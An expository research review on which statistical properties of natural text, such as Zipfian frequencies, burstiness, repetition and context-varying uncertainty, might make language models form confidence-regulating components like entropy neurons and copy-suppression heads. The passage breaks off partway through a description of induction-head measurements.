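# Which statistical properties of natural text must a synthetic language have for a model to develop confidence components?

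## What does it mean for a synthetic language to produce confidence components?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In models trained on ordinary text, researchers have found individual parts, called confidence components, whose main effect is to raise or lower the model's confidence in its prediction. These components recur across text-trained models, but they are not a familiar feature of small networks trained on arithmetic and similar puzzles.

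Text differs from arithmetic in many ways at once. A few words make up much of any page while most words are rare, the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words, words recur in clusters, and the next word ranges from almost certain to unpredictable. A synthetic language is an artificial source of token sequences whose statistics an experimenter sets. Changing one statistic while holding the rest fixed could in principle show which of these differences matter.

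### From text to a probability

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2). Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at each position in the text. Every layer adds its output to that vector. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, giving each a weight that depends on the contents of both positions. A neuron in a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) computes one number from the vector at the current position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

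Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some confidence components work through the two steps after the last layer, LayerNorm and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, with some learned adjustments, so it divides by more when the vector's entries are more spread out. The unembedding is a matrix that turns the result into one raw score, or logit, per token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total.

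*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "All's fair in love and". The next word should be "war", but parts of a model may predict "love" again. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "war", "love" and "peace", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "war" gets a probability of 67%, "love" 24% and "peace" 9%.

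Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "war", which the model gave a probability of 0.67, the loss is about 0.41. The table shows two changes to the same prediction.

| | "war" | "love" | "peace" | Loss if "war" comes next | Loss if "love" comes next |
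|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| All logits halved: 1, 0.5, 0 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| "love" raised by 1: 2, 2, 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Halving every logit makes the prediction less confident without changing the order of the tokens. The last row shows an ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output, usually with its average over many texts, and measure what changes. Suppose an attention head had been lowering the logit of "love" by 1, and its average output has no effect on any of the three tokens. After the ablation, "love" has the same logit as "war", and the loss on "war" rises by 0.35. If the text had continued with "love" instead, the ablation would have lowered the loss by 0.65.

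### The price of confidence

Under cross-entropy, extra confidence adds far more loss when a prediction is wrong than it removes when the prediction is right. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If a model puts 99% on the wrong one, the right one gets 1% and the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. If it puts 60% on the wrong one, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. When the favoured token is right, going from 60% to 99% only lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.01. The 99% prediction therefore has a lower average loss than the 60% one only if the favoured token is right more than about 88% of the time.

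A model can therefore benefit from parts that adjust confidence, and this report considers three kinds. An entropy neuron is a final-layer neuron that changes how spread out the prediction is (usually measured by entropy) while barely changing the ranking of the tokens. Its effect resembles the second row of the table. A token-frequency neuron, also in the final layer, moves the prediction towards or away from the unigram distribution, which is the overall frequency of each token in the training data, ignoring context. A copy-suppression head is an attention head that lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the context. The imaginary head that lowered the score of "love" is an example. All three differ from an induction head, an attention head that, after A B ... A, attends to B and predicts it again.

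Stolfo and colleagues found that one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small behaves roughly as expected from the arithmetic. They capped the neuron's activation at its average and compared losses token by token. The neuron's normal activity slightly increased the loss where the model was right and reduced it where the model confidently predicted the wrong token, which they call hedging. Showing that a component reduces the loss does not explain how training produced it. McDougall and colleagues list curbing overconfidence as one of several speculative reasons why copy-suppression heads form, and write that they do not know which is correct.

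### One right answer or many

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It is a popular task among researchers who reverse-engineer small networks. Every question has only one right answer, so no uncertainty remains once a network has learned the rule.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and it gives probability q to its favourite, which is right with probability p. The average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, confidence above 70% raises the loss. If p is 1, the loss is −ln q, so more confidence always lowers it. Once a model has solved a deterministic task, so that it ranks the right token first in every context, scaling up all its logits therefore always lowers the loss. A component that lowers confidence would not help such a model, though one that raises confidence may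 well help.

Text is different because most contexts have several reasonable continuations. After "She opened the", even a perfect model would have to divide its probability among doors, letters, windows and other things. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the source and training cannot remove it. A network halfway through learning modular addition has only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little evidence and goes away as the network learns. The derivation does not rule out a hedging component that forms during that earlier period and persists. It also does not show that unpredictability alone is enough to produce confidence components. Modular addition also lacks rare words and a large vocabulary, so any of these three differences might explain why it fails to yield the familiar components, if it does fail. The lack of reports is only weak evidence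 that it does.

### What counts as a synthetic language

The term "synthetic language" is broad. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models (2026)* describes a spectrum from formal, highly unnatural languages to ones that people speak. Its languages are near the natural end because they keep the words and word forms of real languages and change only the word order. Near the other end are sequences of token numbers drawn from a table of probabilities.

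A synthetic language lets an experimenter set its statistical properties directly. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language (2025)* includes synthetic languages with vocabularies from 10 to 30,000 tokens. The exponent, which controls how steeply frequency falls from common tokens to rare ones, ranges from 0, where all tokens are equally common, to 4. One family of these languages also has a repeat probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Each variation changes one setting and keeps the others at their defaults. Natural text doesn't allow this kind of control. Removing all the rare words from a corpus, for example, would also change its vocabulary, repetitions and predictability.

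### What "produce" has to mean

A random seed is a number that sets a model's starting weights and other chance elements of training, so two runs on identical data can produce different internal components if their seeds differ. In this report, a synthetic language produces a confidence component if the component appears reliably across seeds when the language has some property, and disappears when the experimenter removes only that property.

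Changing only one statistical property of a language is difficult, because the change can affect other properties too. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) built languages with 10,000 tokens and different frequency distributions. One was Zipfian, the steeply unequal distribution typical of words, in which a token's frequency is roughly proportional to one over a power of its frequency rank. When each token was independent of the one before, replacing the Zipfian distribution with equal frequencies raised the average uncertainty about the next token from 9.5 to 13.3 bits. If a component disappeared after this change, the extra uncertainty might be the cause. In the languages where each token depended on the previous one, Aoyama and colleagues tuned the probabilities, and the uncertainty was between 6.2 and 6.5 bits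 for every distribution.

Their experiment concerns induction heads, not confidence components, but it shows how a property can matter in different ways. They control the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency is the share of positions at which a token from earlier in the context occurs again, and reliability is the probability that the same token follows it as before.

A property is necessary if the component never forms without it. None of the languages with frequency and reliability both at 0.1 produced induction heads, so some repetition of token pairs was necessary. A property is sufficient if the component always forms when it is present. No single property was sufficient here. Even with both repetition settings at 0.9, languages whose tokens were otherwise independent of their neighbours did not produce induction heads. Frequent, reliable repetition was sufficient when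 combined with dependence between neighbouring tokens.

A modulating property affects whether a component forms, but only near a threshold. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the language that had Zipfian frequencies, dependence between neighbouring tokens, and groups of tokens that behave alike, as nouns or verbs do. With both settings at 0.1 or both at 0.9, neither the frequency distribution nor the groups changed the outcome. An experimenter who tested only those extremes would have concluded that Zipfian frequencies don't matter.

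Such verdicts hold for a particular architecture and test. Aoyama and colleagues judged mainly by where heads attend, and some languages that failed on this measure showed partial induction-like behaviour on others. They also used three seeds only for natural text, so the synthetic results do not quite meet the reliability standard set out above.

### How much direct evidence exists

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the statistics of a synthetic language and then test for token-frequency neurons, or for copy-suppression heads of the kind found in GPT-2. Stolfo and colleagues' evidence on entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons comes from finished models trained on natural text, so it can show what the neurons do but not which feature of the text caused them to form.

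The closest thing to a direct test is *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), which trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads and no MLP to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. One series of experiments kept the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list at about 5 while increasing the variance of the gaps. At variances up to 6.8, one head was almost inactive. Between 7.6 and 10.5, it became what the paper calls a copy-suppression head, which lowered the scores of the numbers that the other head copied. From 10.8 upwards, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them.

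So a statistic of the data decided whether a suppressing head formed, even though the task was deterministic. But the resemblance to GPT-2 is only partial. Both heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head has no earlier prediction to respond to. It also has the opposite effect on confidence. When Urdshals and Urdshals ablated it, accuracy stayed the same and the predictions became more spread out, so the head had been making correct answers more confident. This is the direction the derivation allows when every question has one right answer. The number of heads also mattered, not just the spread of the gaps, since models with three or four heads formed a suppressing head on the standard lists and the two-head model did not. The researchers classified the heads by eye and did not check systematically for differences between seeds.

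In one variant in the same paper, Urdshals and Urdshals added real unpredictability by randomly swapping neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, most often when the numbers were close together. The best strategy was presumably still to sort, but with less confidence. The two heads then developed opposite effects, with one apparently copying and the other suppressing. However, their attention patterns differed, and Urdshals and Urdshals treat this as a separate arrangement. The result is suggestive, but it comes from only one altered dataset.

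In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on natural text but left out the loss at every position that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context, which was 31.7% of the data. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token an induction head would copy, six suppressed that token, compared with two after normal training. This may be because, at the remaining positions, any token that had followed the current token earlier in the context was always the wrong prediction. The result is close to direct evidence that the training signal shapes suppressing heads, although the main comparison used only one seed and the experiment did not change the data themselves.

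Training on synthetic data has also produced a different kind of confidence mechanism. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings (2025)* describes transformers trained on four-token sequences made of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Both attributes are correct with a set probability and random otherwise. The models learned to separate true contexts from false ones along a direction in their internal vectors, and used it to adjust their confidence in the attribute. An unpredictable synthetic source can evidently produce some regulation of confidence, but such a direction is not in itself an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron or a copy-suppression head.

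In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied copy suppression by following models through training on natural text. They found that heads which copy a repeated name were already doing harm while the head that later suppresses it was barely active. Suppression may develop only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the data. The experiment that would tell these apart is still missing. Dahiya and Blondin write that researchers would have to change the data or intervene in training so that copying develops differently, and then measure what happens to suppression.

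## Which statistical properties separate natural text from simpler token sequences?

Five properties of text might cause confidence components to form: unequal token frequencies, a large vocabulary with many rare tokens, burstiness, repetition, and uncertainty that varies from one context to the next. Researchers can measure most of them in a corpus (a collection of texts), but they overlap. For instance, unequal token frequencies produce a lot of repetition even if every token is independent of the ones before it.

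### Unequal frequencies

Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word in natural text is proportional to 1/r^α. If α is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common. In English, the exponent α is close to 1. *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words* (2014) reports exponents of 1.05 for *Moby Dick*, 1.15 for *A Tale of Two Cities* and 1.21 for *Great Expectations*.

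Researchers usually estimate the exponent by plotting frequency against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law gives a straight line with slope −α. This is a lenient test, because sorting the words by frequency guarantees that the line slopes downwards. *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2015) instead counts how many words occur exactly once, twice and so on. It fits three versions of the law, which differ mainly in their predictions for rare words, to 31,075 English texts from Project Gutenberg. At the 5% significance level, the best version was compatible with about 40% of the texts, another with 15%, and the third with hardly any.

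Zipf's law is an approximation that fits worst at the two ends of the ranking. Berman and Stapleton (2026) note in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* that the most common words often exceed the predicted frequency and that rare words do not follow the smooth curve. According to *Approaches to the classification of complex systems* (2022), the exponent in large corpora rises from about 1 to 2 or more at some high rank. A synthetic language with an exponent of 1 throughout therefore gives its rarest tokens a larger share of the text than they would have in a large natural corpus.

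A Zipfian distribution may not separate language from noise. Suppose someone types at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely. A formula that Berman and Stapleton take from earlier work gives the resulting "words" a Zipf exponent of ln 27/ln 26, or about 1.01. *Approaches to the classification of complex systems* mentions the contrary suggestion that random typing does not reproduce Zipf's law as it holds in real languages. Either way, an experimenter can make token frequencies unequal without adding any grammar or meaning.

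### A large vocabulary and its long tail

Vocabulary size can mean the number of tokens a model can use or the number of different words in a corpus. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports 31,204 different words in its sample of human text. Web corpora contain far more, partly because they are larger. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimates that OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, contains more than 88 million unique strings, about 1.1% of all its strings.

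An experimenter can vary the size of a vocabulary separately from how unequal its token frequencies are. A vocabulary of 10,000 equally common tokens has no long tail, since each token makes up 0.01% of the data. If the same tokens follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the most common token makes up 10% of the data, the 100 most common make up 53%, and the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up only 7%.

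In real data, these properties tend to change together. Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models train on text generated by earlier models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports that ten generations of this process with LLaMA-2 lowered the exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 and halved the vocabulary in use, from 28,412 to 14,209 words. If a confidence component disappeared during this process, we couldn't tell from these data which change was responsible.

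### Burstiness

Two texts can have identical word frequencies even if the words are arranged very differently. *Beyond word frequency* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2009) measured the gaps between successive uses of the same word in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. It studied the 2,128 distinct words that occurred more than 10,000 times in about 200 million words of text.

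If the text were shuffled, any given word would be equally likely to occur at every position. The probability that the gap between successive occurrences of the word is longer than τ words would then be e^(−τ/m), where m is the average gap. In the real text, the probability was close to e^(−aτ^β), where β measures burstiness and a is a constant set to give the correct average gap. When β is 1, the gaps have the same distribution as in the shuffled text. Smaller values mean more very short gaps and more very long ones.

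The words "theory" and "also" were equally common in the group, with an average gap of about 820 words, but β was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". In the fitted model, the chance of using a word t words after its last use is proportional to t^(β−1). By this formula, "theory" is about 2.1 times as likely as its overall frequency would suggest at 100 words after its last use, and only 0.4 times as likely at 2,000 words. For "also", the figures are 1.25 at 100 words and 0.8 at 2,000.

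β ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 across the words. A word's type of meaning accounted for 32% of the variance in β, and the logarithm of its frequency accounted for 26%. Names such as "Darwin" clustered most, and words such as "hence" and "the", which are useful in any topic, clustered least. Shuffling the words removes the clusters but leaves every frequency unchanged, so burstiness is a separate property from Zipf's law.

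In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), Church measured the same tendency by how much one mention of a word raises the chance of another. He split each Associated Press news document in half. Among documents from 1990, the word "hostages" appeared in the second half of 1.5% overall, 56% of those whose first half contained it, and 0.7% of the rest.

Some words of similar frequency differed widely in how likely they were to recur. A mention of "Kennedy" in the first half of a document raised the chance of one in the second half from 1.2% to 27%, but for "except" the chance rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%. If the chance that a document mentions the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega is p, independent mentions would make the chance of two about p², but Church estimated it at 0.75p. He found that the chance of a first mention depends strongly on a word's frequency but the chance of a second hardly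 does, so even a rare word can be very likely to recur once it has appeared.

These percentages are for a mention anywhere in half a document, so they are much higher than the chance that the next word is "hostages". They also do not measure how soon the second mention comes.

### Just after a word has occurred

Writers seem to wait a while before repeating a word, although burstiness suggests that a word is most likely to recur immediately after its last use. In *A Model of Lexical Attraction and Repulsion* (1997), Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty measured the distances between successive uses of the same word in five million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The frequency of gaps rose with their length up to about 25 words, then fell, and was nearly flat by 400 words.

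The rise at the start shows that a word is less likely to recur just after it is used than a little later. If the chance of recurrence were the same at every position, the shortest gaps would be the most common, because a long gap requires the word to fail to appear many times in a row. Beeferman and colleagues attribute this effect to grammar and to stylistic rules against repeating a word too soon, and call it the lexical exclusion principle. The effect was stronger for uncommon words. They also found it in Japanese newspaper text and in transcribed telephone conversations, though in conversation the peak came sooner.

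The exact position of the peak is less certain than its existence. Beeferman and colleagues modelled each gap as two waiting periods, one for the constraints to wear off and one for the word to come up again. For one group of words, the fitted periods average about 3 and 60 words, which puts the peak of the fitted curve at a gap of about 12 words, not 25. They left out the shortest distances, which a different part of their language model handled, so the data do not cover immediate repetitions such as "the the". They also chose words whose earlier occurrence helps predict a later one, which favours bursty words.

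Soon after a word appears, it can be less likely to recur than it is a little later, but still more likely than average. For both "theory" and "also", Altmann and colleagues found that the most common gap was about 20 words or less, and that gaps much shorter than average were more frequent than in shuffled text. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) describes a stronger effect, in which a word "repels" itself, so that short gaps are rarer than under random placement and the word is more evenly spaced. A model that completely suppressed recent words would predict bursty words poorly, though briefly reducing their probability might help.

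### Repeated tokens and repeated pairs

Gap measurements track one word at a time, while repetition frequency and repetition reliability describe all the tokens in a context. Aoyama and colleagues illustrate both with the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four of its ten tokens have occurred before, so the repetition frequency is 0.4. Of those four, A and E are followed by the same token as before, but B is followed by E instead of C, and F ends the sequence. The repetition reliability is therefore 0.5.

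A model encounters more repetition when it can take in more text at once. In a large corpus of English web pages, Aoyama and colleagues found that more than 95% of passages of 16 tokens or fewer contained no repeated pair of tokens. Passages of 1,024 tokens without a repeated pair were very rare. Researchers who shorten the context to save compute therefore also remove much of the repetition.

### How much repetition comes from chance

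Some of this repetition would occur even if earlier tokens had no effect on later ones. Suppose a source picks each token independently from a vocabulary of 10,000. The probability that two positions hold the same token is the sum of the squares of the token probabilities. If all tokens are equally common, this is 10,000 × 0.0001², or 0.0001. If they follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the token at rank r has a probability of 1/(9.79r), where 9.79 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10,000. The probability of a match is then about 0.017.

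The last token in a context of 64 has 63 tokens before it, so the expected number of earlier matches is 63 times the matching probability. The table gives this result and related ones.

| 10,000 tokens, each independent of the others | Equal frequencies | Zipfian, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that two positions match | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| Expected earlier matches for the 64th token | 0.006 | 1.1 |
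| Chance that the 64th token has occurred before | 0.6% | 31% |
| Repetition frequency over all 64 positions | 0.3% | 21% |

Most tokens at the 64th position are new, but the expected number of matches is still above 1 because a few common tokens account for most matches. The most common token alone accounts for 61%.

The Zipfian source has no burstiness, so seeing a token does not change the chance that it will come up next. Its tokens recur often only because some of them are common everywhere. When a token recurs, the token after it has only a 1.7% chance of matching the one that followed any given earlier occurrence. Replacing the Zipfian frequencies with equal ones, while changing nothing else, also removes almost all the repetition.

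Repetition can also be informative in a corpus without Zipfian frequencies. This happens if each document draws its tokens uniformly from its own random set of 100, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000. All 10,000 tokens are then equally common over the whole corpus, but two positions in the same document match with probability 0.01, so the 64th token has 0.63 earlier matches on average. The repetition is informative because once a token has appeared, its probability at any later position in that document rises from 0.0001 to 0.01.

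Tokens repeat in natural text for two reasons. A word like "the" recurs mainly because it is common, while "Noriega" recurs because the document is about him. A count of repeated tokens combines both kinds of repetition, but a model benefits from learning from the context only in the second case. Training experiments are needed to determine which kinds make a model copy.

### Uncertainty that varies between contexts

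The entropy of the next token in a given context, in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Aoyama and colleagues estimated an entropy of about 6.2 bits for natural text with a 10,000-token vocabulary when only the previous token is known, equivalent to a choice among about 74 equally likely tokens. Tokens drawn independently from their Zipfian distribution were much less predictable, at 9.5 bits.

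Averages like these don't show how much the uncertainty varies between contexts. Suppose every context in one language has two equally likely continuations, while in another language half the contexts have only one possible continuation and the other half have four equally likely ones. The average uncertainty is 1 bit in both. An ideal model of the first language always gives its top token 50%, so it never has to adjust its confidence to the context, but an ideal model of the second has to switch between 100% and 25%. When tokens are independent, the uncertainty cannot vary, however unequal the token frequencies are, because every context has the same distribution of next tokens.

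The variation is hard to measure in natural text. Most long contexts occur only once, so researchers can't count what usually follows them. They can instead compute the entropy of a trained model's predictions at each position, as Berman and Stapleton did with film reviews, although they reported averages. This entropy can differ from the uncertainty of the text because the model may be wrong about the probabilities.

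### Unpredictable or merely unfamiliar

A model's average loss in a context is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric uncertainty, plus the extra loss from predicting the wrong probabilities. Suppose one of two tokens comes next 70% of the time. A perfect model has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms, as before). A model that gives that token a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.76, and more evidence could remove the extra 0.15. The uncertainty is epistemic when the error comes from too little evidence, but a small network or unfinished training can also cause extra loss.

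Zipfian frequencies create epistemic uncertainty because they leave some contexts with very little evidence. Suppose a learner sees a million examples, each pairing one of 10,000 context tokens with one of two answers. The more likely answer has a true probability of 0.7 in every context, and the learner estimates this probability separately for each context by counting. With n examples of a context, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n).

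If the contexts are equally common, the learner sees each of them about 100 times, and the standard error is 0.046. If their frequencies are Zipfian, it sees the most common context about 102,000 times, with a standard error of 0.0014, and the rarest about 10 times, with a standard error of 0.14. A learner trained on Zipfian data therefore has reason to be less sure of its estimates in rare contexts, even though the aleatoric uncertainty is the same in every context.

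A large vocabulary can make evidence scarce even when all contexts are equally common. If each context consists of two tokens instead of one, there are 100 million possible contexts, and a million examples cannot cover them. Zipfian frequencies also make the evidence uneven. More data would help in either case, since a hundred times as many examples reduces every standard error to a tenth. Neural networks can also do better than counting by applying what they have learned about common tokens to rare ones that behave similarly. Rare contexts are not a problem if tokens are independent of their context, because the same prediction is then right in every context.

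People who study text face the same difficulty. Church found that his estimates became unstable for words with small counts, so he grouped words of similar frequency and checked them against a different year of news.

Trained networks provide some evidence of this. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each character had one fixed label, so the labels had no aleatoric uncertainty. With Zipfian training data, the models learned the labels of the ten most common characters but stayed at chance on rare ones when the context didn't help. This fits the counting argument, but rarity may not be the whole explanation. Models trained on equally common characters did not memorise the labels either, because they relied on labels that appeared earlier in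 the context. Chan and colleagues also note that rare items in natural data are often bursty, so a model may be able to learn about them from context.

### From words to tokens

Most of these measurements concern words, but language models usually work with subword tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose these tokens, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

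Shrinking the vocabulary of natural text makes its token frequencies less Zipfian. In *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, He, Zeng and Jiang (2025) measured how well a straight line fits the logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, where 1 is a perfect fit. English text scored 0.69 with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, 0.83 with 10,000 and 0.94 with 30,000. The score barely changed between 30,000 and 50,000.

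*Linguistic Laws Meet Protein Sequences* (2024) appears to disagree, since it finds that byte-pair tokens of English follow Zipf's law well at every vocabulary size. The two results may be compatible, because the paper compares the slope of the plot with −1, and a curved plot can have an average slope of −1.

Berman and Stapleton found that merging changes predictability too. As they merged more pairs in a collection of film reviews, the exponent approached 1 and the entropy of the overall token frequencies rose, quickly at first and then slowly. Models trained on the reviews also showed weaker attention between nearby tokens. This makes sense because merging a predictable sequence such as "t", "h", "e" into one token leaves less to predict from context, though attention only indirectly measures how much tokens depend on one another. A formula that treats tokens as independent overestimated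 the entropy of the models' predictions about threefold with few merges but was close with many.

Splitting rare words into subword tokens inflates the number of repeated token pairs, as Aoyama and colleagues note. If a tokenizer divides "Noriega" into "Nor" and "iega", every further mention repeats that pair, and "Nor" almost guarantees "iega", although the writer has repeated only one word. Splitting also complicates the evidence on short gaps. A writer may wait 25 words before using "Noriega" again, but "Nor" can return much sooner if the tokenizer also splits "Norway" and "Norman" after "Nor".

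## Which data properties have been shown to make a model copy from its context?

A copy-suppression head can only suppress copying done by another part of the model, so a synthetic language that never leads a model to predict a token because it appeared earlier is unlikely to produce such a head, whatever its other statistics. The properties that lead to copying may therefore be necessary for copy suppression, though they may not be sufficient.

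Most of the evidence concerns induction heads or in-context learning, the ability to use information in the current context without changing the model's weights. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which training stores a fact in the weights so the model can recall it in any context.

Models trained on natural text learn to copy early in training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three language models that use about a billion parameters per token. About two-thirds of the heads that passed Xu's test for induction heads at the end of training already passed it within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Other heads passed early but later stopped passing, so only about a third of the heads that passed at either stage passed at both. A suppressing head would have copying to respond to for nearly all of training, though not always from the same heads.

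### Labelling handwritten characters

Much of the research on data properties goes back to the character-labelling experiment by Chan and colleagues. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth. Three more showed a second character, so the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the images were chosen at random from 1,600 characters, so the ninth character had only about a 0.5% chance of appearing in the context.

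Every character kept its label throughout training, so a model could answer a bursty sequence either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from its weights. Chan and colleagues used two tests to see which strategy a model had learned. In the first, the context contained two new characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model had to get the answer from the context. The second used familiar characters but left the final one out of the context, so the model had to recall its label.

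Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the first test and worse on the second. Chan and colleagues then fixed this share at 90% and varied the number of characters. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. In this task, in-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters.

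Part of the reason may be that each character becomes rarer as the number of characters grows, which leaves fewer chances to memorise its label. But this isn't the whole explanation, since models with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each. Some models used the context at first and later relied more on their weights. An experimenter who tests only the finished model could therefore miss copying that developed and then faded.

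In another experiment, each character had several possible labels, and the choice stayed the same within a sequence but varied between sequences. More labels per character led to more in-context learning. This may be because a model can't tell from its weights alone which label a sequence uses. If a character has m equally likely labels, a model that relies only on its weights can do no better than give each a probability of 1/m, for a loss of ln m, or 1.39 for four labels. A model that copies the label from a bursty sequence can reduce the loss to zero. With only one label per character, both strategies can reach zero, so copying has no lasting advantage.

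Varying the images had a similar effect. Models relied more on their weights when a character always appeared as the same image than when it appeared in twenty people's handwriting. Chan and colleagues had not expected this, because varied images make the problem harder. The variation apparently hampered memorising more than the use of context.

### What unequal frequencies added

All of these results came from characters that were equally common over the whole dataset, so copying did not require Zipfian frequencies. Chan and colleagues next gave the 12,800 characters unequal frequencies. As the Zipf exponent rose, the models became worse at in-context learning and better at recalling the ten most common characters, but near an exponent of 1 they did well at both.

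The share of the data made up by the most common characters helps to explain this. With equal frequencies, any ten characters make up less than 0.1% of the data. With an exponent of 1, the ten most common make up about 29%, so they are worth memorising, but a model still has to use the context for the other 71%, which models never managed to memorise. With an exponent of 2, the top ten make up 94%, so a model gains little from learning to use the context.

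Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may depend on how they trained the models, so its match with natural language, whose exponent is also close to 1, may be a coincidence. The data alone were not sufficient. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never learned to use the context, even with the same data and a similar number of parameters.

### From labels to text

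Chan and colleagues left next-token prediction to future work, and their task differs from it in ways that matter for confidence. The training loss covered only the final label, while a language model has to predict every token, including many that do not repeat anything. Copying the ninth character's label was also certain to be right whenever that character had appeared earlier, whereas copying in text is often wrong.

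Their test of in-context learning compared only the scores of labels 0 and 1. A model would have counted as correct if it gave the right label a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the remaining 97% spread over other labels. The results therefore show which of the two labels a model scored higher, but not how confident it was.

Aoyama and colleagues note that bursty sequences raise repetition frequency and repetition reliability together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They report that Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, made burstiness a continuous variable and also found that skewed frequencies matter. But Reddy's experiment again used a classification task.

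### Why repetition speeds up learning

Repetition can also help a model learn where to attend. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d entries, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. A simplified model has to learn both this function and that only the last vector matters.

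At the start, the model spreads its attention evenly over all T vectors, so the relevant one gets only 1/T of it. The irrelevant vectors drown out the signal, which makes it hard to learn the function to apply to the relevant one. Attention can't improve at first either, because attending to the right vector doesn't help until the model has partly learned that function. Progress is slow until then. Afterward, improvements in attention and in the function speed each other up, and the loss drops suddenly.

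Zucchet and colleagues derived that the initial plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to T√d, where T is the sequence length. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, its copies together start with B/T of the attention, and the plateau shortens to T√d/B. Four copies in a sequence of 512 therefore give about the same plateau as one copy in a sequence of 128. Simulations matched this closely. In a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, the plateau shortened in proportion to B^0.8, so four copies made it about a third as long.

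They also tested repetition across sequences by putting the same special vector in the relevant position in a fraction p of the training sequences. This divides the predicted length of the plateau by √(p²d + (1 − p)²), so when d is 64 and p is 0.5, the plateau is about a quarter as long. The model quickly learns what to do with the special vector, which helps it learn where to attend sooner. The learned attention then helps with all the other vectors.

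The very common tokens of a Zipfian language might help a model in the same way, although one special vector only roughly approximates a Zipfian distribution. The repetition helped only temporarily. It slowed learning later in training, and in more realistic networks it led to overfitting.

Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition also speeds up learning in an associative recall task, where the model sees a list of pairs and has to complete one of them. An induction head can do this task, but a larger vocabulary and a longer list of pairs delayed its formation. A large vocabulary makes memorising harder, which favours the use of context, but it can also make the copying mechanism slower to learn.

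### Repetition in language data

Aoyama and colleagues extended the question to next-token prediction. Most of their models were transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on a billion tokens. Induction heads normally need at least two layers because they rely on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each position. The induction head uses this record to find the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

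To test a model, they gave it a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. The first copy is unpredictable, but the model can predict the second by copying the first. They used three kinds of measurement:

- The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, during the second copy, to the token that it should copy.
- Logit attribution measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of that token, compared with the other tokens in the sequence.
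- Associative recall measures whether the whole model ranks the token first, and how high it ranks it on average.

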